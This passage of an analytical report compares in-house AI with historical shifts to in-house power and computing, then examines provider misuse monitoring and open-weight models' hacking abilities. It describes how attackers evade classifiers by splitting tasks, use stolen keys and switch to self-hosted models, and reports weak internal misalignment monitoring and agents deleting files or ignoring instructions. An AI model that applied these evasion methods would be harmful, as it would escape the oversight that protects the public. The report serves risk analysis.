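| 1904 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 28% |
| 1909 | 1.67 | 2.91 | 36% |
| 1919 | 8.97 | 6.65 | 57% |
| 1929 | 21.79 | 12.05 | 64% |
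| 1939 | 28.82 | 16.01 | 64% |
| 1954 | 72.34 | 19.17 | 79% |
| 1962 | 105.73 | 21.05 | 83% |

By 1919 most factory capacity ran on purchased power, even though the purchased share had fallen by nine points in the five years to 1904. At the time, that fall could have been read as a sign that factories were abandoning the utilities.

Falling costs drove the change. Alternating current let utilities send power over long distances, so they could build fewer, larger stations, and steam turbines made large stations much cheaper per unit. Utilities also merged to reach enough customers, and they worked to win them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how Detroit Edison offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and install them free of charge. Utilities won over small firms that could not have afforded a power plant, and companies building new factories. They had less success with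 companies that already had generators, because few wanted to write off working equipment.

Customers' ability to generate their own power also affected what utilities charged. According to Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*, utilities faced severe competition between 1905 and 1915 from isolated plants, which generated power for their owners' use. In the same years, utilities widely adopted the demand charge, which bills customers partly for their highest rate of use. Neufeld argues that the charge let utilities set different prices for different customers in response to this competition. A factory could therefore benefit from being able to generate its own power even if it kept buying from a utility.

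Distrust of the utilities hardly features in these accounts, although customers had some reason for it. By the late 1920s, sixteen holding companies controlled more than three-quarters of American generation. But Georgia, New York and Wisconsin had set up commissions to regulate utilities in 1907, and more than twenty other states soon followed. Regulation made it safer to depend on a single supplier. Klein and colleagues discuss the economist Victor Goldberg's argument that such regulation can protect a customer's "right to be served".

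Regulation later helped reverse the trend slightly. Utilities' share of American electricity generation fell from 97% in 1979 to 91% in 1991, after a decade of steep price rises and a 1978 federal law that made utilities buy power from certain independent producers. Much of the non-utility capacity belonged to chemical and paper companies, which needed heat as well as power and often had waste they could burn. Their plants run day and night, so the generators are seldom idle.

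Factories never stopped generating their own electricity, even when utilities were most successful. The capacity of factory motors running on self-generated power was about seven times as large in 1962 as in 1909. Self-generated power's share fell because purchased power grew much faster.

### Corporate computing after Kodak

In July 1989 the photography company Eastman Kodak agreed to have IBM build and run a computer centre for it, in what Westfair Online calls "an unusual agreement". Hundreds of Kodak's staff moved to IBM. Ilan Oshri, a professor at Loughborough University, told Computer Weekly that the deal was the turning point for the outsourcing industry.

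In the 1980s, companies regarded their computer systems as strategic assets. A few years later, consultants were advising them to outsource computing along with the cafeteria and the post room, and promising savings of 10% to 50%. Kodak's director of information technology said the decision depended on whether a company wanted "to manage commodities". A computing manager at Southland compared outsourcing to "the electric company; you use less, you pay less". *The Information Systems Outsourcing Bandwagon*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports both remarks and a forecast that a fifth of the Fortune 500 would sign outsourcing deals by 1994.

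The word "bandwagon" implies that companies were copying one another. Loh and Venkatraman, two management researchers, concluded in 1992 that Kodak's deal had led other companies to imitate it, which people came to call the Kodak effect. *Diffusion of Information Systems Outsourcing* tested this on 175 firms that outsourced between 1985 and 1995 and found no such effect. A mixture of imitation and outside influences, which would include suppliers' sales efforts and press coverage, best fitted the pattern of adoption, so companies probably did copy one another to some extent.

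Some companies later brought the work back in-house. JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion outsourcing contract with IBM in 2002 but ended it in 2004, shortly after merging with Bank One, and about 4,000 staff returned to the bank. The bank said the merger had made it large enough to do the work well itself, so scale appears to have mattered more than any breach of trust. Most large companies kept outsourcing at least part of their computing.

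### Do outsourcing decisions follow the theory?

Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and calls them "broadly corroborative". He founded the theory, so he had a stake in the answer, but the number of tests is impressive. They cover many industries, including some where the specific asset is large physical equipment.

Transaction cost economics has a much weaker record on computing. *Beyond transaction cost economics*, a review of 31 journal articles, found that only 49% of 73 findings on information technology outsourcing supported the theory. The figure was 47% when researchers used the theory to predict what companies would do, and 54% when they used it to recommend what companies should do. This isn't necessarily as bad as a coin toss, because a test can also be inconclusive. Still, a theory supported by only about half of its tests can't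 reliably predict which companies will run their own AI.

Later research suggests the results are mixed partly because the theory could explain companies' choice of contract type while the outsourcing industry was young, but not once the market had matured and buyers could compare many similar suppliers. AI services are still young by that standard, so the theory may suit them better now than in ten years. Managers can also overestimate the risk of hold-up, especially when people who sell an alternative encourage their fears.

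### Public cloud and Dropbox's partial return

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. A young company no longer had to buy servers before it knew how many customers it would have, and it could rent more within minutes. Other large technology companies followed, and renting became the normal choice for new software businesses.

Dropbox stored its users' files on Amazon's servers in its early years. By late 2015 it had moved about 90% of them to its own system, and when it listed on the stock market in 2018 it reported savings of about $75 million over two years. Dropbox had unusually good reasons to build, because storage was its whole business, its needs were enormous and fairly predictable, and it could design machines for that single task. Even so, it kept using Amazon for some customers and some kinds of work.

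Dropbox also depended on a competitor, since Amazon sold a rival file service, but the reported savings are enough to explain why it moved from Amazon's cloud to its own servers. A retailer that needs ten times its usual computing power every December would have lost money by doing the same. Regulation has not forced a general move back to in-house servers either.

### What favours buying AI, and what favours building

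Companies have more reason to buy when products are standard, and AI models have become easier to substitute for one another. Brookings quotes the chief executive of Intuit, a financial software company, calling large language models "commodities". It argues that this protects customers, since a software company that loses access to one model can move to a comparable one or to a Chinese open-weight model. Customers may also be quick to look elsewhere. *This is why we can't have nice things* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic tried to remove Fable from its flat-rate programming plans, users protested and began to consider OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic changed its mind.

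Contracts give AI customers less protection than state commissions gave electricity customers. In the United States, even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. Brookings describes a proposal by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, to ban AI companies from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers, but considers such a law unlikely for now. A company whose AI provider also competes with it therefore has a reason to build its own model, or at least to keep an alternative ready.

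Companies also have more reason to build when the training data are specific to their own work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has urged companies to create private tests of model performance and to train models on records of their own work, so that each improvement produces material for the next. He calls this loop the firm's new intellectual property. Microsoft profits from selling the tools, but his argument fits well with Grossman and Hart's theory, which implies that a company should control a model if its own effort makes the model valuable.

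Steady, heavy use matters because an idle server costs almost as much as a busy one. Take a server with eight chips at $3 an hour each, which costs $576 a day. At the average price that Ramp found businesses paying in September, $0.68 per million tokens, the same money buys about 850 million tokens:

$576 ÷ $0.68 ≈ 847 million tokens a day

A company that uses fewer tokens than this would save money by renting, even before counting the salaries of the people who run the server. The threshold is higher if the company can rent a cheap open-weight model. A host can also fill a server's quiet hours with other customers' work. In the 1880s, Edison's company similarly encouraged factories to run motors by day on generators it needed mainly for lighting at night.

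The table applies these conditions to the five steps from renting to building.

| Step | What favours buying | What favours building | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a closed model in one's own cloud account | Several similar models; no fixed cost | Little, unless the provider competes with the customer | Lasts as the usual choice for general work, often with a second supplier |
| Self-hosting an open-weight model | Hosts run the same model at higher utilisation | Heavy, steady use; data that must stay inside | Lasts in large or secretive organisations; others rent from a host |
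| Fine-tuning that model | Hosts offer it as a service | Specific data; very little computation | Spreads widely, though often on a host's machines |
| Continuing its pretraining | New base models soon overtake the result | A supplier that competes; a large private store of text or code | Stays with a small number of technology companies |
| Training from scratch | Enormous economies of scale at the frontier | Unusual data; a national or commercial need for full control | Rare at the frontier; more common for small specialised models |

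Fine-tuning is unusual because a company can control the result without owning the machines. If the contract lets the company take the tuned weights elsewhere, it gets most of the control that Grossman and Hart describe, while the host bears the risk of idle hardware. The bank with its loan files might reasonably stop at fine-tuning. A software company in Cursor's position has more reason to go on to further pretraining, since its main suppliers sell competing products and its customers' coding sessions are an unusually rich source of training data.

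### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

An AI provider may process a factory's designs, contracts and plans, whereas a power company's meter shows little more than how much electricity the factory uses. AI customers therefore have a reason to distrust their provider that electricity customers never had, which should make in-house AI more common than the history of electric power would suggest.

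But a company can protect much of this knowledge without running a model. It can keep its tests, its examples of good work and its records of past decisions on its own systems, and send a provider only what each task requires. The provider still sees those requests, but the company can take everything else to a competing provider. Williamson notes that buyers can often redesign a product to make it less specialized, though it then performs somewhat worse. Software that works with several models is an example.

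In 1905 a factory that wanted its own power had to buy an engine and a generator, but open weights let a company that wants its own AI download a model that cost somebody else millions of dollars to train. *This is why we can't have nice things* revisits its own 2023 prediction that AI would develop like cloud computing, with a few providers serving everyone. The prediction failed because a model is a file that can appear online overnight, while a competitor to Amazon's cloud would have to build data centres.

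Downloading an open-weight model for free removes the cost of developing it but not the cost of running it. Economies of scale still favour specialists in running models, because a host can serve the same public file to thousands of customers. This is probably why so much open-weight use takes place on rented services. Open weights also limit what closed providers can charge, much as isolated plants limited the utilities' prices, so customers may have less need to leave a closed provider even as leaving becomes easier.

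Owned models also age much faster than generators. A factory's steam engine could work for decades, so its owner was slow to abandon it. A downloaded model may look dated within a year, although the same chips can run its successor. Companies can therefore move into or out of ownership more easily than factories could, and surveys taken a year apart may show large swings that mean little.

Nobody relied on electricity companies to notice dangerous customers, as people do with sellers of nuclear fuel or synthetic DNA, so a factory that left the grid to generate its own power did not remove a safety check. The history of electricity can help predict how many organisations will run their own AI, but not how much harm might follow.

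### How long the shift is likely to last

In-house AI will probably last as a minority practice alongside a much larger rental market. Companies moved in-house mostly because of price, so a change in prices could send them back to renting. The companies most likely to stay in-house are those with constant heavy use, a supplier that competes with them, or data they can't share outside the company. Many others will probably rent open-weight models, fine-tune them on a host's machines, and return to closed models for their hardest work.

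Three developments could change this forecast. Another sudden cut-off, especially one affecting several providers at once, would make a second supplier less useful and self-hosting more attractive. Laws guaranteeing customers continued service would have the opposite effect, as state regulation did for electricity. And if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models, most companies would have to rent again, because very few could train a replacement.

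The number of organisations running their own models could grow even as their share falls, if total AI use keeps rising quickly. Factories' own generating capacity kept growing for half a century while utilities took most of the market. For frontier risk, the number matters more than the share, because a group that misuses a self-hosted model is just as hard to detect when millions of other organisations rent theirs.

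## What can an AI provider see and stop that nobody sees in a self-hosted model?

The value of a provider's monitoring depends on how often it actually catches attackers, and on where they go after a ban.

### How centralised monitoring works

A provider first checks who its customers are. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran. When it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Determined users often get past these checks. Many of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involve people in those three countries.

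Classifiers then check individual requests and answers. In May 2026, one blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project aimed to change how easily the virus spreads and evades immunity, which could help a vaccine designer or a weapons programme.

A classifier can miss a harmful project if each request looks ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Providers therefore also link activity across sessions and accounts. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account at a French advertising agency. The sites shared hosting and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

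Human investigators work out what such patterns mean. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. In the chikungunya case, the application seemed to come from civilian scientists, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked the requests, but the company investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to American models.

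The provider can then ban the accounts and tell the authorities, the victims or other AI companies. OpenAI once warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. The tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan account that was producing batches of 50 political posts written to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

Providers also use what they learn to improve their safeguards after a model's release. Anthropic recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, for example. If nothing else works, a provider can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June.

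| Step | What a provider can do | What remains with a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Verify or refuse a customer | Nothing, since anyone can download the weights |
| Classifiers | Block single requests and answers | Only the filters that the operator chooses to run |
| Linking activity | Compare sessions, accounts and customers | The operator can compare its own users, but nobody sees across organisations |
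| Human review | Investigate suspicious patterns | The operator's own staff, if it keeps logs |
| Bans | Close every account it can link to an actor | An employer can bar an employee, but nobody can bar the operator |
| Reports to authorities | Pass on names, methods and technical traces | The operator or its victims can report what they notice |
| New safeguards | Change the service for all customers | The developer can publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
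| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Nothing, since existing copies keep working |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing weights permanently removes these options. A host that rents out an open-weight model can still monitor and ban its own customers.

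Investigators can detect some attacks without seeing the attacker's prompts. Google's security researchers draw partly on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins at other organisations, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A later edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. Investigators like these can find an attack planned with a self-hosted model, but usually only after it has reached a victim.

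### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes just over 40 cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they aren't typical of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Cases | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 5 main cases | Intruders had stolen data from governments, companies and political groups |
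| Influence operations | 9 | Some material had aired on state media or local radio; most of the rest reached few real people |
| Surveillance | 10 | Mali's intelligence service had a system covering about 25 million SIM cards |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Biological research | 5 | Claude had helped with grant applications, study plans and toxin design; the report describes no attack |
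| Fraud | 1 | At least 25,000 people had talked to false dating profiles |
| Copying Claude's abilities | 7 Chinese developers | Alibaba alone had collected answers from more than 151 million exchanges |

Anthropic uncovered seven of the nine influence operations and all six weapons cases through its own detection or investigations. It learned of one of the other two influence operations from the OpenAI tip and the other from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

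Monitoring works best when an operation takes a long time to prepare. A social media company usually sees propaganda only after someone posts it, but an AI provider may see the planning and writing. Anthropic banned one commercial surveillance vendor while its product was still a pilot, and stopped the French agency's news sites before they had built a real audience.

Anthropic intervened much later in the cyber cases. People it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A French-speaking activist working alone got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. Banning such people can stop them from using Claude to attack the next victim, but it doesn't recover the data they have already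 stolen.

Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accused seven companies of doing this covertly with Claude, including Moonshot and Zhipu, which publish the Kimi and GLM models. Anthropic says the copied abilities can include dangerous ones, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. If a provider misses such a campaign, some of the abilities it sells under monitoring may later be available to download in open-weight models.

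Other reports show a similar range of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including deceptive job schemes, comment spam and covert influence attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, four on covert influence and three on scams.

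Google's reports concentrate on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that was probably developed with AI. Such exploits attack flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

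### How much providers miss

None of these reports can show what share of misuse a provider catches. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for serious misuse in a year. It missed about 111 offenders if it caught 90% of them, and 9,000 if it caught 10%. Its annual report could look the same either way, and a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The 832 accounts are also only a subset of Anthropic's bans, limited to those with enough detail for a thorough analysis.

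The cases show that some misuse gets through. Anthropic might not have found the Kenyan and Wagner-linked operations without outside tips. It also admits that its safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

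Apart from one copying campaign, none of the September cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that their stronger safeguards deter misuse, that criminals prefer cheaper models, or that Anthropic failed to detect the people misusing Fable and Mythos. There is some evidence for deterrence. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

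Classifiers also have a limit that better engineering may not remove. In two of the biological cases, researchers designed new toxins that could become either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

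Providers also have to watch the models themselves, since an AI agent can do harm that no user asked for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against the company's intentions is low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, agreed as a best guess but was less confident. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributes the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

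The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Much of the monitoring covers models working inside Anthropic, so the review is only indirect evidence of how well the company catches criminals among its customers. Still, weaknesses in internal monitoring are worrying because a company has more access to its own systems than to anyone else's. OpenAI has similar problems. METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

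### When a law-abiding company leaves

The bank that reads loan applications would probably never have appeared in a threat report. How much misuse goes unseen depends on who leaves the provider, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10,000 ordinary companies move in-house, and in one of every 1,000 somebody would seriously misuse the model within a year. If the provider would have caught five of those ten cases, and the companies' own security teams now catch two of the five, the move hides three cases. Suppose instead that ten criminals leave, and the provider would have caught five of them. Criminals don't report themselves, so their move hides all five cases, two more than the move by 10,000 companies.

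The loss is smaller still if the company had zero data retention, but criminals and covert programmes value that protection too. The platform in the chikungunya case sent its scientists' requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid their content. Anthropic learned more from the platform's developers, who used Claude outside that service and described the scientists as customers.

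Law-abiding users are harder to identify than one would think from these numbers. The French agency ran its false news sites alongside ordinary commercial work, and the Kenyan operator used the same method to promote shops. In a Russian group developing attack drones, eight of nine accounts did only routine freelance work. Anthropic's cases include no clear example of a rogue employee misusing an honest employer's account, but a provider could easily mistake such an employee for a normal user. If a company like the French agency switched to an in-house model, its provider would no longer see either the honest work or the propaganda.

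Provider monitoring did not help much against stolen credentials in the September cases. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. To the provider, both looked like the customers whose keys they had taken. Another criminal stole keys from an AI vendor and used the same methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model.

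These people wanted access to models they could not otherwise use or did not want to pay for. A bank that ran only an open-weight model would have no such key to steal. They might still want the bank's chips, though, and nobody outside the bank would see what they ran on them.

Misbehaving agents are a stronger reason for concern. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (METR, 2026), which METR's president gave to a subcommittee in September, covers the July break-in at Hugging Face and patterns in agent incidents across the industry. If a rented agent starts deleting files without permission, the provider can check whether it does the same for other customers and change the model for all of them. A bank with its own copy might see only one incident and blame its own software. Still, OpenAI's experimental models carried out the July break-in, so keeping a model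 with its developer does not guarantee control.

A provider would keep most of its ability to spot threats across customers if ordinary companies switched to self-hosted models, because that ability depends mainly on whether the people who worry investigators keep using its models. Anthropic learned of the attack on thirty AI companies because the attacker was using Claude, and it would have seen the same activity if all thirty victims had hosted their own models. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search worked because the researchers were still using Claude.

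### Do banned users move to open-weight models?

Some of the people Anthropic banned were already using self-hosted models alongside rented ones. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance system used Claude to write the software, but the finished product runs on local models. Anthropic's ban therefore ended the design work but left the system running. A Chinese defence researcher writing software to plan attacks on air defences also connected it to a model on an internal network. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. They had all prepared these alternatives before the bans, so the cases show that a ban has limits but not that it drives people to open weights.

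Hackers are at least discussing moving to self-hosted models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes Russian-language forums where they shared ways around GLM-5.2's safeguards soon after its release in June 2026. Travis Lanham, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said an attacker could run the model with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". A threat analyst at Halcyon, another security company, said criminals could now make their own tools with GLM-5.2 instead of buying stolen keys. Both warnings come from people whose companies sell protection, and a consultant told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor.

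Many people who lose access try to get it back. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of Anthropic's ban and was using new consumer accounts within weeks. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban.

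The trade in stolen keys also suggests that attackers still value hosted models. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article on Google's findings from late 2025, reports that most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini. One criminal product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private AI built for malware, but it actually combined commercial and open-source tools. But that research predates GLM-5.2, and attackers who can't build a model may now be able to download one that is good enough.

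Attackers can use different models for different tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an apparent surveillance operation that used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may switch between models at different stages of their work. Someone could write ordinary code with Claude and do only the incriminating part with a model on a private machine, in which case the provider would see nothing unusual.

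Providers' records don't show how many banned users switch permanently to self-hosted models. Anthropic may detect and report a banned user who opens a new Claude account, but it can't see what happens to one who downloads GLM-5.2 and never returns. The published cases therefore overstate the share of banned users who come back. A ban probably delays a determined attacker and leaves them with a less capable model. AISI puts the gap between the rented model and the best downloadable one at four to seven months of progress in hacking skills.

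## How dangerous are the models that an organisation can download and run?

Researchers use the term "capability lag" for the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from four to about ten months. Much of the variation arises because testers measure different abilities and define a match differently.

The danger of a downloadable model depends on how capable the best models are, as well as how many months it lags behind them. A six-month lag mattered little when the best models could barely hack. It has mattered more since April 2026, when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The lag is roughly how long software makers have to fix their products before anyone can download a similar model.

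### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted the time since the last date when no closed model had been clearly better.

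The measured lag depends heavily on what "clearly better" means in that definition. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI redraws the benchmark results at random many times and counts a match if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws. This rule favours open-weight models. When Epoch AI required them to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

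The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI gave the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 14 times better:

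10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about eight months behind the frontier and as capable as GPT-5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement with CAISI. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

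Across a range of tests, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects. An organisation choosing a model for its own work will probably see a lag closer to the private figure, since its documents are not in any public test.

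### Why the estimates for hacking differ

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually take an expert with ten years' practice. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), did about as well as the best closed models from February. V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

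GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both did worse on longer tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leading model at hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles with long tasks.

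CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI on the short tasks. It rates the model's hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the hacking scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

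| Tester | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
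| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months (for 2023 to late 2025) to four months in 2026. All of the estimates leave out models that the leading companies keep to themselves, so the true lag behind the frontier is longer.

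### Kimi K3 in the British and American tests

A model can be only months behind and still fail at the step an attacker cares about most. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before its developer, Moonshot, was due to release the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Their first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for each stage, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to running any code it chooses on the target (arbitrary code execution). Kimi K3 earned 32% of the marks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,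 study shows*.

The difference was much larger at the final stage, arbitrary code execution. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. Its 32% came entirely from partial attacks, many of which would be little use to a criminal without more expert work.

The second test used the simulated company network on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

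One success in ten is thin evidence, since it fits a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But suppose the rate really is 10%. An attacker who could try ten times would then have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

An attacker could afford many attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Defenders are a more serious obstacle, but the simulation has none, and no alarm goes off when the model makes a mistake. In a real company, failed attempts might well expose the attacker. The designers also deliberately left a route through the network. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

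They call the assessment preliminary, partly because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3. They had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got much less help from those models than these scores imply. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting either task.

### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

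In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai had trained the model on practice hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company reported a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

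DeepSeek's experience is a reason to discount a developer's own scores, but outside tests support the main point. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months before the article. Vonk (2026) sets out the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

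One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on it themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has accused it of copying Claude. However, they also cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry honest users as well.

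If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, its lag in that skill is about four months, shorter than Barry's six to seven. A model trained heavily on one kind of hacking can catch up in that kind while remaining further behind in others. The shorter lag is the relevant one for an attacker who only needs a working exploit.

In the most practical result so far, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the problem was. But Firefox's developers publish the code for fixes before the finished update reaches users, so publishing a fix may now put users at risk until the update arrives.

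### Biology

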